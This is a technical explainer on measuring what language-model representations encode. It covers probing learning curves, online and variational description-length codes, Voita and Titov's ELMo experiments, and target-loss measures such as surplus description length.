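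Pimentel and Cotterell tested the idea on English, Basque, Marathi and Turkish. For each task, they ran 50 experiments, with training sets from a single example to the whole treebank. In each experiment, they picked a random probe design with zero to two hidden layers, 32 to 1,024 units per layer and a dropout rate between 0 and 0.5, and used it for every representation. They compared BERT, fastText and random word vectors in all four languages, and added ALBERT and RoBERTa in English.

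In part-of-speech tagging, random vectors were the hardest to extract information from, but with enough data their curve slowly approached fastText's. This was clearest in English, which has by far the largest of the four treebanks. The convergence fits the theory, since both kinds of vector identify the word and so have the same mutual information with its tag. ALBERT did better than BERT and RoBERTa in English. In the other three languages, multilingual BERT was about as informative as fastText.

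In dependency labelling, the ranking of fastText and the contextual encoders reversed as the amount of data grew. With few examples, the English curves for BERT and its relatives fell below zero, meaning that a probe using their vectors did worse than one that only counted how often each label occurred. The fastText curve stayed above zero even then. With plenty of data, the contextual encoders did better than fastText, and ALBERT led in English. Pimentel and Cotterell attribute the negative values to overfitting, which is easy when the vectors have many dimensions and the prior is weak.

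The depth of that dip probably depends on their method. A true Bayesian learner averages its predictions over all the parameter values that remain plausible. They could not compute this average for a neural network, so they used the single most probable set of values, which tends to make predictions overconfident. Their prior also allowed very large weights. A probe with less confident predictions might have avoided most of the loss, so the negative values are better evidence about this kind of probe than about BERT. The designs were also chosen at random, so the probe changes from one point on the curve to the next, which adds some noise.

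The tagging curves also led them to reconsider a 2020 argument by Pimentel and others that researchers needed harder tasks than part-of-speech tagging, because simple and complex probes did about equally well on it. The curves show that tagging is hard when labels are scarce, so researchers can still use it to distinguish encoders in that setting.

### Which question each amount of data answers

According to *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, a probing experiment can test the hypothesis that a certain family of probes, trained in a specific way on a specific dataset, predicts a property better from a given representation than from a baseline. The amount of data is part of that hypothesis, so the best amount depends on what the researcher wants to know.

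Training probes on a small dataset shows which encoder is most useful to someone with few labels. The choice of size isn't arbitrary if the application determines it. A developer who has 100 labelled conversations for training a monitor should compare encoders using 100 conversations, even if a different encoder would win with 100,000.

Plenty of data and a powerful probe are a good choice for a researcher who suspects that an encoder has discarded a property. If the probe fails, a shortage of examples is less likely to be the reason. Success is harder to interpret, because a probe trained on an untrained encoder's outputs might do just as well.

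A perfect probe trained on unlimited data would measure how well the sentence determines the label, which is a fact about language. A probe meant to measure what the network itself could use should also have unlimited data, but it should resemble the part of the network that reads the vectors. A small training set would be misleading here, because the network's later layers learned to read those vectors by training on far more text than any probe sees.

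To find out how easily a probe can extract a property, a researcher needs the whole curve of probe performance against the amount of training data. If two encoders' curves cross, they show where the ranking changes, but not which encoder is better overall.

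## How does an online code turn a learning curve into one number?

A researcher who wants one score instead of a whole learning curve can add up the losses along the curve. An online code does this so that the total is the number of bits one person would need to send all the labels to someone who already has the representations. In 2020, Voita and Titov proposed that probing studies report this number, the description length, instead of accuracy.

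### Sending labels with a probe

Suppose Alice and Bob both have the representations of n words, but only Alice has the labels. She wants to send the labels to Bob in as few bits as possible. If both have the same probe, she can use fewer bits by giving short codewords to labels to which the probe assigns high probability.

Suppose the probe gives one word a probability of 1/2 for noun, 1/4 for verb, and 1/8 each for adjective and adverb. Alice and Bob can use the codewords 0, 10, 110 and 111 for these labels, in that order. None of these is the beginning of another, so Bob always knows where a codeword ends. If a codeword has k bits, no longer string that begins with it can be another codeword, which rules out a fraction 2^(−k) of the strings of any given longer length. These fractions can't add up to more than 1, so once they add up to 1, Alice can shorten one codeword only by lengthening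 others. If the probabilities are right, the average length is smallest when a label with probability p has a codeword of −log₂ p bits, as in this example.

Usually −log₂ p is not a whole number, but Blier and Ollivier (2018) note in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* that if Alice codes many labels together, rounding adds at most one bit to the whole sequence. A label with a probability of 0.99 takes about 0.015 bits, and one with a probability of 0.01 takes about 6.6. The total code length is the probe's average loss multiplied by the number of labels, so researchers can calculate it without building the code.

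Without a probe, Alice and Bob can give all K possible labels the same probability. Each label then takes log₂ K bits. This uniform code needs 5.49 bits for the label of each of the 950,028 tagged words in the Penn Treebank training set, or 5.2 million bits in total.

However, Bob does not have Alice's probe and can't train one without the labels. She could send him the weights, but the default probe in Voita and Titov's experiments has about 2 million of them. At 32 bits each, they would take 66 million bits, almost 13 times as many as the uniform code needs for the labels.

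### The online code, block by block

In the online code, Bob trains the probe himself, so Alice doesn't have to send it. They agree in advance on the probe's architecture, the training algorithm, the random seed, and the points t₁ < t₂ < … < t_S = n that divide the dataset into blocks.

Alice sends the first t₁ labels with the uniform code. Now both of them have t₁ labelled examples, and each trains a probe on these. The data, algorithm and seed are the same, so the two probes are identical. Alice uses hers to code the labels of the next block, and Bob uses his to decode them. Then both train a new probe on all t₂ examples, use it for the following block, and continue until Bob has every label. Voita and Titov write the total length as

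L_online = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p_i(y from t_i + 1 to t_{i+1} | their representations), summed over i = 1, …, S − 1,

where p_i is the probe trained on the first t_i examples.

Each probe codes only labels that were not in its training data, so its cost per label is an estimate of its held-out loss. If the examples are independent draws from the task, the expected length of the code is

t₁ log₂ K + Σ (t_{i+1} − t_i) × L(A, φ, t_i),

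where L(A, φ, t_i) is the height of the learning curve at t_i, in bits. The online code therefore adds up points on the learning curve, weighting each by the number of labels in the block that follows it. If every block contains one label, the total is L(A, φ, 0) + L(A, φ, 1) + … + L(A, φ, n − 1), which is the area under the curve when the horizontal axis is not logarithmic.

Larger blocks save computing time, but they make the code longer if the curve is falling, because the last label in a block takes as many bits on average as the first. Voita and Titov ended their first block at 0.1% of the data and roughly doubled the end point each time until they reached 100%. The ten training sets add up to about 100% of the data, so one pass through all of them takes about as much computation as one pass through the full dataset. The probe trained on half the data codes half of the labels, and the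 probe trained on a quarter of the data codes another quarter.

The online code's length also grows with the probe's complexity, although Alice never sends any weights. Viering and Loog report a theoretical result that the loss of a probe with d parameters approaches a + d/(2n) nats. Summing this over n examples gives roughly na + (d/2) ln n nats, so each parameter adds about ½ log₂ n bits to the floor of na nats. Blier and Ollivier give the same expression for codes that send the parameters explicitly, under strong assumptions about the model and the data.

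Neural probes do not meet those assumptions. On the Penn Treebank, the parameters of a linear probe on ELMo would add about 460,000 bits under the formula. Voita and Titov's default probe has about 45 times as many weights, but on ELMo's first recurrent layer its entire online code for the tags is under 100,000 bits. Methods such as early stopping can keep a large probe from behaving like one with millions of free parameters.

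### A worked example

Suppose a task has four possible labels, so the uniform code uses 2 bits per label. A researcher compares representations A and B on 1,600 examples, split into blocks that end at examples 100, 200, 400, 800 and 1,600. The losses below are invented.

| Labels coded | Examples used to train the probe | Loss with A | Loss with B | Total bits with A | Total bits with B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
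| 1–100 | None (uniform code) | 2 | 2 | 200 | 200 |
| 101–200 | 100 | 0.9 | 1.4 | 290 | 340 |
| 201–400 | 200 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 450 | 540 |
| 401–800 | 400 | 0.75 | 0.6 | 750 | 780 |
| 801–1,600 | 800 | 0.72 | 0.3 | 1,326 | 1,020 |

For example, encoding the 200 labels from 201 to 400 with A takes 0.8 bits each, or 160 bits, which raises A's total from 290 to 450.

The loss curves cross between 200 and 400 training examples, but B's total at 400 labels is still 90 bits higher because it had a greater loss on the earlier labels. B recovers 60 of those bits in the next block, which ends at 800 labels. In the last block it saves 0.42 bits per label, so it makes up the remaining 30 bits after about 72 labels. A therefore has the shorter code for a dataset of 800 examples and B for one of 1,600, so the ranking can still depend on dataset size.

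For a loss curve of the form a + b/√n, the total over n examples is roughly a·n + 2b√n. If two such curves cross, the better representation therefore needs about four times as many examples to overtake on total description length as it does to overtake on loss. In the earlier example with floors of 0.30 and 0.20, the losses were equal at 1,600 examples, and the totals are equal at 6,400.

Blier and Ollivier describe the same delay, which statisticians call the catch-up phenomenon, in a large convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. After 1,000 images, the network needed fewer bits per label than the uniform code, but its total code length didn't fall below the uniform code's until 5,000 images. They reduced the delay by switching between models during transmission, for instance between copies of one network trained for different lengths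 of time. A probing study could switch between small and large probes on the same representation. Switching between representations A and B would give a shorter code than either alone, but wouldn't show which is better.

The total can also be split into the bits needed to encode the labels with the final probe and the extra bits needed because that probe had to be learned. If we use the losses after 800 examples as those of the final probes, A's 1,326 bits split into 1,152 for the labels and 174 for learning, and B's 1,020 bits split into 480 and 540. B's final probe predicts the labels much better than A's, but B's probe needs more examples to predict them well. Voita and Titov treat the extra bits as the size of the model. Two theoretical papers, *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) and *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026), call a gap of this kind the regret of the code.

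### From Rissanen to probing

The code comes from work on minimum description length, the principle that a good model lets one describe the data briefly, even counting the description of the model. Jorma Rissanen introduced the principle in 1978 and in 1984 described codes in which the sender keeps updating the model's parameters. The sender does not have to transmit the parameters because the receiver knows the rule for estimating them.

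In the same year, the statistician Philip Dawid set out a similar approach to testing forecasts, which gave the online code its other name, the prequential code. In *Prequential Analysis*, Dawid explains that the word combines "predictive" and "sequential". The method compares each forecast with the outcome, which is never used to make that forecast. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) credits both Dawid and Rissanen with the underlying idea.

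Blier and Ollivier brought the online code to deep learning in 2018. They asked whether networks with millions of parameters compress their training labels even after counting the bits needed to describe the network. On MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits, the uniform code needed 199 kilobits and their best online code needed 4.1. On CIFAR-10, the figures were 166 and 45.3 kilobits. The networks with the shortest codes also reached test accuracies of 99.5% on MNIST and 93.3% on CIFAR-10.

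In *Learning and Evaluating General Linguistic Intelligence*, Yogatama, de Masson d'Autume and colleagues (2019) used the online code to measure how quickly language models learn a new task. They wrote that a model that reaches 90% accuracy with 100 examples and then stops improving is arguably preferable to one that needs a million examples to reach 90% and levels off at 92%. Comparing final accuracy would favour the second model. They also noted that the online code is related to the area under the learning curve.

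In one experiment, Yogatama and colleagues trained BERT on several other language tasks before SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles. This raised its final F1 score, a measure of overlap with the correct answers, only from 86.5 to 87.1, but it shortened the online code from 102.4 to 31.7 kilobits. A major reason was that the model could already answer questions before training on SQuAD, so they did not have to use the uniform code for the first 10,000 examples. BERT's own weights changed during training, so they were not probing a frozen encoder. Voita and Titov took the code from this line of work and applied it to probes.

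### Paying for the weights directly

Voita and Titov also used a variational code, in which Alice does send the weights, but only as precisely as necessary. She and Bob agree on a prior distribution α over the weights. Training produces another distribution, β, which is narrow for weights that must have exact values and wide for those whose values hardly matter. The length of the code is

L_var = KL(β ‖ α) − E over weights θ drawn from β of [ Σ log₂ p_θ(yᵢ | φ(xᵢ)) ].

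The first term is the number of bits needed to send the weights, and the second is the number needed to send the labels. A weight whose distribution stays close to the prior takes few bits to send. Training the probe to minimise the whole expression balances accuracy against simplicity, and the method Voita and Titov chose also removes units the probe doesn't need.

The starting probe took 1,024 inputs from ELMo and had two hidden layers of 1,000 units each. Training on real part-of-speech tags, using ELMo's first recurrent layer, cut the probe to 664 inputs and hidden layers of 55 and 35 units. With control labels, where each word type has a random tag, the probe kept 824 inputs and hidden layers of 272 and 260 units. The larger network for control labels suggests that the probe had to store many separate facts about words.

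The online code is easier to use than the variational code because it needs only an ordinary probe and repeated training. Neither code is guaranteed to find the shortest possible description, so both give upper bounds on its length. These bounds can differ greatly. On MNIST, Blier and Ollivier's best variational code was 22.2 kilobits, more than five times as long as the online code. In Voita and Titov's experiments, the two code lengths were much closer. They suggest that Blier and Ollivier's result may be due to the particular variational method.

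### Real tags and random tags

In their main test, Voita and Titov checked whether description length distinguishes real part-of-speech tags from control labels. They used the Penn Treebank and the two-hidden-layer probe that Hewitt and Liang had found to have low selectivity. Layer 0 in the table is ELMo's word embedding, which is the same for a given word in every sentence, and layers 1 and 2 are recurrent.

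| ELMo layer | Labels | Accuracy (%) | Online code (kilobits) | Variational code (kilobits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Real | 93.7 | 173 | 163 |
| 0 | Control | 96.3 | 302 | 267 |
| 1 | Real | 97.5 | 96 | 85 |
| 1 | Control | 91.9 | 515 | 470 |
| 2 | Real | 97.3 | 115 | 103 |
| 2 | Control | 89.4 | 717 | 612 |

(Their compression ratios imply that a kilobit here is 1,024 bits, so 96 kilobits is about 0.10 bits per word.)

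On layer 0, the probe predicts random tags more accurately than real ones, but the random tags take about 1.7 times as many bits to send. Random tags depend only on the word, so with enough examples the probe can memorise nearly all of them. It is less accurate on real tags because they also depend on the sentence, which layer 0 does not represent.

The code is longer for the control labels because the probe learns them slowly. A few hundred words may be enough for the probe to learn that words with similar vectors tend to have the same real tag. That doesn't help with random tags, so each new word type takes many bits to encode until the probe has been trained on examples of it. The length of the online code includes these early bits, which final accuracy leaves out.

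Description length also separates layers 1 and 2 more clearly than accuracy does. Accuracy differs by 0.2 points, but the description length is 20% greater for layer 2. Part of this contrast comes from the units, since a small change in accuracy near 97% is a proportionally larger change in the number of errors. Even so, the probe makes only 8% more errors on layer 2.

The online code differs from accuracy in two ways, because it uses loss and adds up the whole learning curve instead of taking the last point. Loss alone could separate two representations with similar accuracy, even at a single training size. Comparing the online code with the final probe's loss on held-out words would show how much the summing contributes.

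### Trained and untrained ELMo

Voita and Titov then compared trained ELMo with an untrained version on seven edge-probing tasks. To make the untrained version, they kept the trained word embeddings and replaced the weights above layer 0 with random matrices. The table gives the results for layer 1 of each version. The first column of code lengths is for the embeddings alone.

| Task | Accuracy (%), untrained | Accuracy (%), trained | Code (kilobits), embeddings | Code, untrained | Code, trained |
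|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 95.7 | 97.8 | 462 | 294 | 192 |
| Type of phrase | 77.6 | 86.4 | 1,149 | 1,081 | 570 |
| Grammatical relation between words | 90.3 | 94.0 | 175 | 106 | 74 |
| Type of named entity | 93.5 | 95.0 | 40 | 35 | 27 |
| Semantic role (such as who did the action) | 84.4 | 91.9 | 381 | 365 | 212 |
| Whether two phrases refer to the same thing | 90.7 | 92.9 | 60 | 65 | 51 |
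| Semantic relation between phrases | 69.1 | 75.2 | 15.9 | 11.8 | 8.8 |

The trained encoder has the shorter code on every task. For parts of speech, the untrained encoder's code is 53% longer, although its accuracy is only 2.1 points lower. For semantic roles, its code is 72% longer. Voita and Titov take such results as evidence that description length shows differences between encoders that accuracy obscures.

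Much of code length's apparent advantage disappears if we compare errors instead of accuracies. For parts of speech, the probe makes 95% more errors on the untrained encoder than on the trained one, a larger relative gap than in code length. For semantic roles, it makes 93% more. The relative gap is clearly larger in code length than in errors on only two of the seven tasks, phrase types and semantic relations. So these results don't show that the code generally separates trained from untrained encoders better than an error count.

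The trained embeddings probably help keep the gap small. A network with random embeddings, like Zhang and Bowman's untrained encoders, would probably have a longer code.

Voita and Titov also report that the untrained encoder gains less than half as much from context as the trained one. They measure the gain by the compression ratio, the uniform code's length divided by the online code's length. For parts of speech, this ratio is 24.5 for the embeddings, 38.5 for the untrained layer and 58.8 for the trained one.

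Measuring in bits changes the comparison. Relative to the embeddings, the untrained layer saves 168 kilobits on parts of speech and the trained layer saves 270, so random context provides 62% of the trained layer's saving. It provides more than half on grammatical and semantic relations, but only about a tenth on types of phrase and semantic roles. The untrained layer does worse than the embeddings at deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing.

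The online and variational codes usually agree in these experiments, but not always. On that same task, the variational code for layer 2 is shorter with the untrained encoder (54.3 kilobits against 56.8), while the online code is shorter with the trained one (55 against 65). For named entities and semantic relations, the online code is slightly shorter for layer 2 of trained ELMo, and the variational code is shorter for layer 1. These margins are small, and the two codes agree better on large differences than on small ones.

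### Ten probes and five random seeds

A measure is more useful if its ranking does not depend on arbitrary details of the probe. To check for such dependence, Voita and Titov repeated the Penn Treebank experiment in ten settings, combining one or two hidden layers with 1,000, 500, 250, 100 or 50 units per layer.

On layer 0, accuracy was higher for control labels in eight of the ten settings. It was higher for real tags only with the two 50-unit probes, which had less capacity to memorise. The online code was shorter for real tags in all ten settings and on every layer.

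The code's length for real tags was also fairly stable. It ranged from 87 to 96 kilobits on layer 1 and from 107 to 116 on layer 2, so the two layers' ranges did not overlap. The length for control labels varied much more. On layer 1, it was 477 kilobits with the largest one-hidden-layer probe and 790 with the smallest. The size of the gap between real and control labels therefore varied with the probe, although their ranking was stable.

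Accuracy ranked layers 1 and 2 just as consistently in this test, with layer 1 ahead in all ten settings. The two measures differed when Voita and Titov kept the default probe and changed only the random seed. With one seed, accuracy was 97.48% for layer 1 and 97.31% for layer 2, but with another it was 97.38% for layer 1 and 97.48% for layer 2. The two layers' code lengths stayed well apart over five seeds.

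The code may be this stable partly because it uses far more held-out labels. Accuracy on the Penn Treebank test set is measured with one probe on 56,684 words. An online code uses ten probes to code about 949,000 words, each by a probe that was not trained on it. Averaging over more probes and words cancels some of the random variation, which makes the code a more precise measurement, but five seeds and one dataset are not enough to show how precise it would be elsewhere.

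### How researchers use the code now

Soon after 2020, researchers were also using description length outside the study of grammar. In *Adversarial Scrubbing of Demographic Information for Text Classification*, Basu Roy Chowdhury, Ghosh and colleagues (2021) wanted to remove information about gender, race or age from BERT's representations. They therefore preferred a longer code, which meant that a probe had more difficulty extracting the information. They reported description length alongside the probe's F1 score on eight datasets, and found that their method lengthened the code for the protected attribute.

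*Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations* (2025) uses the online code to measure how much effort a probe needs to extract gender. *Probing Subphonemes in Morphology Models* (2025) applies it to features of speech sounds in models of word formation, and reports compression ratios so that readers can compare languages with datasets of different sizes. The ratio still depends partly on dataset size, however. In the invented example, A's ratio rises from 1.8 at 400 labels to 2.4 at 1,600.

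*Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (Sun, Atanasova and colleagues, 2026) uses the code to evaluate explanations instead of representations. A highlight explanation scores each word in a prompt by how much it influenced the answer. The probe receives the five highest scores and predicts whether the model answered from the supplied text or from what it had learned in training. If the explanation is informative, encoding the labels should take few bits per example.

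Sun and colleagues also estimated the mutual information between the scores and the labels, but considered that measure prone to overfitting. The two measures showed similar trends. When the supplied text contradicted what the model had learned, the best of the four explanation methods typically removed only about a fifth of the uncertainty about where the answer came from.

Newer versions of the online code can avoid retraining a probe from scratch for every block. In *Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction*, Pagani, Cominelli and colleagues (2026) fed pure sine waves to one of the Chronos time-series forecasting models and trained probes to predict the frequency band from its internal vectors. A single probe coded each new batch of labels before training on it. They mixed older examples into each update, a technique called replay, to approximate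 training on all the earlier data.

Pagani and colleagues warn that raw code lengths depend on the number of examples, so they report the space saving, 1 − L_online/L_uniform. A saving of zero means that the probe compresses the labels no better than the uniform code, and a saving close to 1 means that the labels take almost no bits to encode. They ran 100 trials to choose the probe settings that minimised the total code length.

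As a control, Pagani and colleagues replaced the true labels with uniformly random ones. If each example's label is drawn independently, almost no compression is possible. Blier and Ollivier prove that any given code has at most roughly a one in a thousand chance of saving more than about 10 bits. A probe could memorise all its training labels and still fail to compress the next batch. This control can therefore reveal an error in the experiment, such as labels leaking between batches, but it can't measure how readily the probe memorises. In Hewitt and Liang's control, by contrast, a probe can learn a word's random label from one occurrence and use it to code the next.

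## Does description length remove the dependence on dataset size?

Description length still depends on the dataset size n, because it sums a probe's losses over only the examples in the dataset. Whitney and colleagues raised this objection in 2020, the year Voita and Titov proposed the measure for probing, and suggested fixing a target loss instead of an amount of data.

### Three measures on one curve

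Whitney and colleagues compared the existing measures by locating each on the learning curve. The final loss is the height of the curve at n, and accuracy is likewise measured at n. Mutual information corresponds to the height the curve approaches with unlimited data, if the probe can represent the true probabilities. Description length is the area under the curve from zero to n.

Changing n therefore changes the first and third measures. Mutual information doesn't depend on n, but it doesn't measure how hard the information is to extract. For example, an encrypted message has high mutual information with the plan it encodes, even if nobody can decrypt it.

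As n grows, the description length per label approaches the same limit as the loss. The ranking by description length therefore shifts from the small-data ranking to the unlimited-data ranking, but more slowly than the ranking by loss does. Reporting compression ratios, as *Probing Subphonemes in Morphology Models* does, can't change the ranking, because the uniform code has the same length for every representation of the same labels.

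### ELMo layers and handwritten digits

To see whether this matters in practice, Whitney and colleagues repeated the part-of-speech experiment on ELMo with different amounts of data. The results are in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

| Labelled words | Measure | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 461 | Final loss | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.87 |
| | Description length | 885 | 1,009 | 1,018 |
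| 474,838 | Final loss | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| | Description length | 92,403 | 52,649 | 65,469 |

With 461 words, the code is shortest for layer 0, the word embeddings, but with 474,838 words it is shortest for layer 1 and longest for layer 0. Two researchers using description length on datasets of different sizes could therefore disagree about which layer best represents parts of speech.

At 461 words, the final losses on layers 0 and 1 are almost equal, but layer 0's code is 12% shorter. The code length includes the losses at smaller training sizes, which must have been lower on layer 0.

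The second experiment compared three representations of MNIST's handwritten digits: raw pixels, an autoencoder's code, and the last hidden layer of a small network trained to classify the CIFAR-10 photographs. With 60 digits, the description length was 94 nats for the autoencoder, 123 for the CIFAR-10 network and 147 for the pixels. With 31,936 digits, it was 2,165 for the CIFAR-10 network, 4,898 for the autoencoder and 5,002 for the pixels.

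By then, the pixels had a lower final loss than the autoencoder (0.10 against 0.13 nats per label), but their code was still 103 nats longer. If the gap in loss stayed the same, the two codes would be equally long after about 3,400 more labels. The ranking by description length would then reverse at roughly 35,000 digits, which is fewer than the MNIST training set contains.

### How far the code lags behind the loss

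The delay occurs because the online code encodes labels with probes trained on only part of the data. In Voita and Titov's schedule, probes trained on a quarter or half of the data encode three quarters of the labels, and a probe trained on the full dataset encodes none.

Coding one label at a time gives the fourfold delay described earlier for loss curves of the form a + b/√n. Blocks that double in size lengthen it. Half of the labels then have an estimation error of b/√(n/2), a quarter have b/√(n/4), and so on. The average is

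(b/√n) × (0.71 + 0.50 + 0.35 + …) ≈ 2.41 b/√n.

A single probe has that estimation error when it trains on about n/5.8 examples. So for curves of this form, the online code on n labels ranks encoders the same way as the loss of probes trained on that many examples. On the 950,028 words of the Penn Treebank, description length would give the same ranking as the loss of probes trained on about 163,000 words. Someone who wants to reward fast learning may welcome the extra weight on small training sets, but the dataset's size still determines how small those sets are.

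### A target loss instead of a dataset size

Whitney and colleagues proposed choosing a loss ε that counts as solving the task, and then measuring what it costs to reach it. Their simpler measure is the ε sample complexity, the smallest number of examples at which the probe's expected loss is no higher than ε:

εSC(φ, A, ε) = min { n : L(A, φ, n) ≤ ε }.

The other is the surplus description length, which adds up the loss above ε along the whole curve:

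SDL(φ, A, ε) = Σ max(0, L(A, φ, i) − ε), summed over i = 1, 2, 3, …

On a plot of the learning curve, ε is a horizontal line. The sample complexity is the dataset size at which the curve first reaches the line, and the surplus is the area between the curve and the line. In the online code, the surplus is the extra code length from learning the probe during transmission instead of starting with a predictor whose loss is already ε.

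The surplus is guaranteed to be finite only if the subtracted loss, ε, is strictly above the lowest possible loss, H(Y | X). In their first version of the surplus, Whitney and colleagues subtracted H(Y | X) itself and described the result as bounded, which isn't generally true. If a probe's loss after n training examples exceeds this minimum by about d/(2n) nats, as in the standard theory for d parameters, the surplus grows without bound, like (d/2) ln n.

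To estimate the two measures, they trained probes at 10 to 20 training sizes, spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale, and repeated each size four or eight times with different samples and starting weights. For the surplus, they treated the loss as constant between consecutive sizes, as the online code does. For the sample complexity on ELMo, they measured the loss at more sizes within the interval where it first fell below ε.

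If the loss never reaches ε, the dataset is too small, and both measures become lower bounds. The table shows the results for ε = 0.1 nats with the larger datasets.

| Task | Representation | ε sample complexity | Surplus description length (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | CIFAR-10 network | 3,395 | 261 |
| | Pixels | 31,936 | 1,837 |
| | Autoencoder | more than 31,936 | more than 1,705 |
| Parts of speech | ELMo layer 0 | more than 474,838 | more than 40,883 |
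| | ELMo layer 1 | 237,967 | 2,765 |
| | ELMo layer 2 | 474,838 | 7,070 |

With 60 digits or 461 words, the measures gave only lower bounds and therefore no ranking. Their main practical advantage is that they avoid rankings that more data would overturn, such as the one loss and description length gave here.

Sample complexity can rank two representations before the surplus does. With 31,936 digits, sample complexity already puts the pixels ahead of the autoencoder, because only the pixels have reached the target loss. The surplus doesn't yet rank them, because it is 1,837 nats for the pixels and is only known to be at least 1,705 for the autoencoder. If the autoencoder's loss stayed 0.03 nats above the target, its surplus would pass the pixels' after about 4,400 more digits.

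The surpluses for ELMo are harder to trust. By definition, a surplus can't be smaller than the description length minus nε. For layer 2, that minimum is 65,469 − 47,484 = 17,985 nats, but the reported surplus is 7,070. The surpluses for the other two layers are also below their minimums, while those for the digits fit the formula. Whitney and colleagues may have used different training sizes to compute the two ELMo measures, so the order of the layers is better evidence than the size of the gaps between them.

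They also proved that the surplus can be estimated accurately, but the proof requires many independent datasets. Suppose a researcher wants a 95% guarantee that an estimate based on training sizes up to 10,000 is within 1,000 nats. The bound then requires about 645 datasets, or 6.5 million labelled examples. They resampled a single dataset in their experiments, so the guarantee doesn't apply.

### The choice of n becomes a choice of ε

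The invented representations A and B from the worked example illustrate the effect of setting a target loss. Between 100 and 800 training examples, A's loss falls only from 0.9 to 0.72 bits, while B's falls from 1.4 to 0.3. The table uses only the training sizes from that example and counts 2 bits for each of the first 100 labels.

| Target ε (bits) | Sample complexity, A | Sample complexity, B | Surplus, A (bits) | Surplus, B (bits) |
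|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 100 | 400 | 110 | 180 |
| 0.7 | more than 800 | 400 | more than 206 | 260 |
| 0.6 | more than 800 | 400 | more than 366 | 300 |

A reaches a target of 0.9 bits first, but only B reaches 0.7 within the available data, so the ranking depends on the target ε instead of n. When two falling loss curves cross once, the faster learner is first to reach any target above the loss at the crossing, and the representation with the lower floor is first to reach any target below it.

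With a target of 0.7 bits, the two measures could rank A and B differently however much data is added. If A's loss fell to 0.7 by 1,600 examples, A would need four times as many examples as B but would have the smaller surplus, 206 bits against 260. This is because A's loss is only slightly above the target for most of that time, whereas B's starts far above it. If A's loss levelled off at 0.72, its surplus would grow without limit and B would be better on both measures.

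Fixing ε is still an improvement over fixing n, which lets the supply of labels determine the ranking, often by accident. With ε fixed, more labels can settle an undecided comparison but can't reverse a settled one, as long as the curves fall steadily and the measurements are accurate.

The choice of ε matters for the ELMo layers too. With 474,838 words, layers 1 and 2 had losses of 0.08 and 0.09, so they only just met the target of 0.1. No layer would have met a target of 0.07. Layer 0 had the shortest code at 461 words, so its loss must have been lower than layer 1's at some smaller size. There is therefore some lenient target that layer 0 would reach first.

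Whitney and colleagues give two kinds of advice on setting ε. The first is for practitioners, who should take it from the design specification. If a system needs to detect objects correctly in 80% of frames and labels are expensive, the best representation is the one that reaches 80% with the fewest labels. (Sample complexity can use accuracy or loss, but the surplus requires loss because it is a code length.) This is good advice because the reason for the target doesn't depend on the dataset.

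For research benchmarks, they recommend training a large model on the raw inputs of the full dataset and using its validation loss as ε. This ensures that the inputs contain enough information to reach the target, but not that a small probe can reach it from a given representation. It also makes the comparison depend on dataset size again, because a larger dataset would usually give the large model a lower loss and so a stricter ε. If one dataset led to a target of 0.9 bits and a larger one to 0.7, the benchmark would rank A higher in the first case and B higher in the second. Publishing one value of ε would at least make later studies comparable with each other.

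A linguist who wants to know which layer represents syntax better has no design specification that sets ε. Measuring the sample complexity at different values of ε would reproduce the learning curve with its axes swapped.

### Dependence on the probe

Sample complexity and surplus both measure how efficiently a particular training procedure uses a representation. A different probe could reverse the ranking at the same ε. In the parity example, a probe that uses Gaussian elimination reaches a very low target from the raw bits, but a linear probe never does. Whitney and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest combining several probes.

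Li, Bornschein and Hutter (2023), in *Evaluating Representations with Readout Model Switching*, developed such a combination for the online code. They train several kinds of probe on the same representation. Before seeing each label, they average the probes' predictions, giving more weight to probes that have recently predicted well. A simple probe can get most of the weight when there are few examples and a larger one can take over later, so a researcher doesn't have to choose one in advance.

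Switching adds little to the code length. By Li and colleagues' bound, two switches among four probes over 50,000 labels would add at most about 24 nats, compared with thousands of nats for the digit experiments above. They found that a simpler mixture, which assumes one probe is best throughout, gave much longer codes because the best probe changes with the amount of data.

Combining the predictions of several probes reduces the dependence on the choice of probe, although researchers still have to choose which probes to include. The result still depends on the dataset size, n, because the code still covers every label in the dataset. Applying a target loss to the combined predictions could at least partly address both problems.

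### When loss doesn't fall steadily

Whitney and colleagues assume that more data never makes the expected loss worse, and argue that any reasonable learning algorithm behaves this way. *A Survey of Learning Curves with Bad Behavior* (2022) finds the same expectation throughout the research literature but gives counterexamples. Viering and Loog stress that performance can get worse even on average over all training sets, so these counterexamples aren't just the result of unlucky samples.

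Suppose a probe's loss falls to 0.09 at 500 examples, rises to 0.40 at 768, where the number of examples equals the length of the vector, and falls to 0.05 by 2,000. For ε = 0.1, the sample complexity is 500, even though a probe trained on 768 examples would be much worse. Measuring the loss only at 300, 800 and 2,000 examples would miss the first crossing and give an estimate of 2,000. The surplus includes the temporary rise by definition, but an estimate of the surplus that stops at the first crossing leaves it out.

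Yan and colleagues rarely found badly behaved curves for logistic regression but often found them for networks with hidden layers, so the assumption seems reasonable for a regularised linear probe and less safe for other probes. Description length doesn't depend on this assumption, because the area under a curve has a definite value whatever the curve's shape.

### The 2023 objection to code lengths

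Ray Choudhury and Kalra questioned whether code lengths can compare encoders at all when the dataset is large. They start from a standard approximation for the length of a code,

L(D) ≈ L(D | θ̂) + (p/2) log n + C,

where θ̂ is the best-fitting set of parameters, p is the number of parameters, and C is negligible for large n. The first term is the cost of the labels given the fitted probe, and the second is the cost of the probe itself.

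Minimum description length was designed to choose between two classes of model for one dataset. They argue that probing does the reverse, using one class of probe on two datasets, the vectors from the trained encoder and those from the random one. Since p and n are the same for both, they conclude that the code lengths don't depend on the dataset when n is large, so it is unclear why description length would be a better way to compare encoders.

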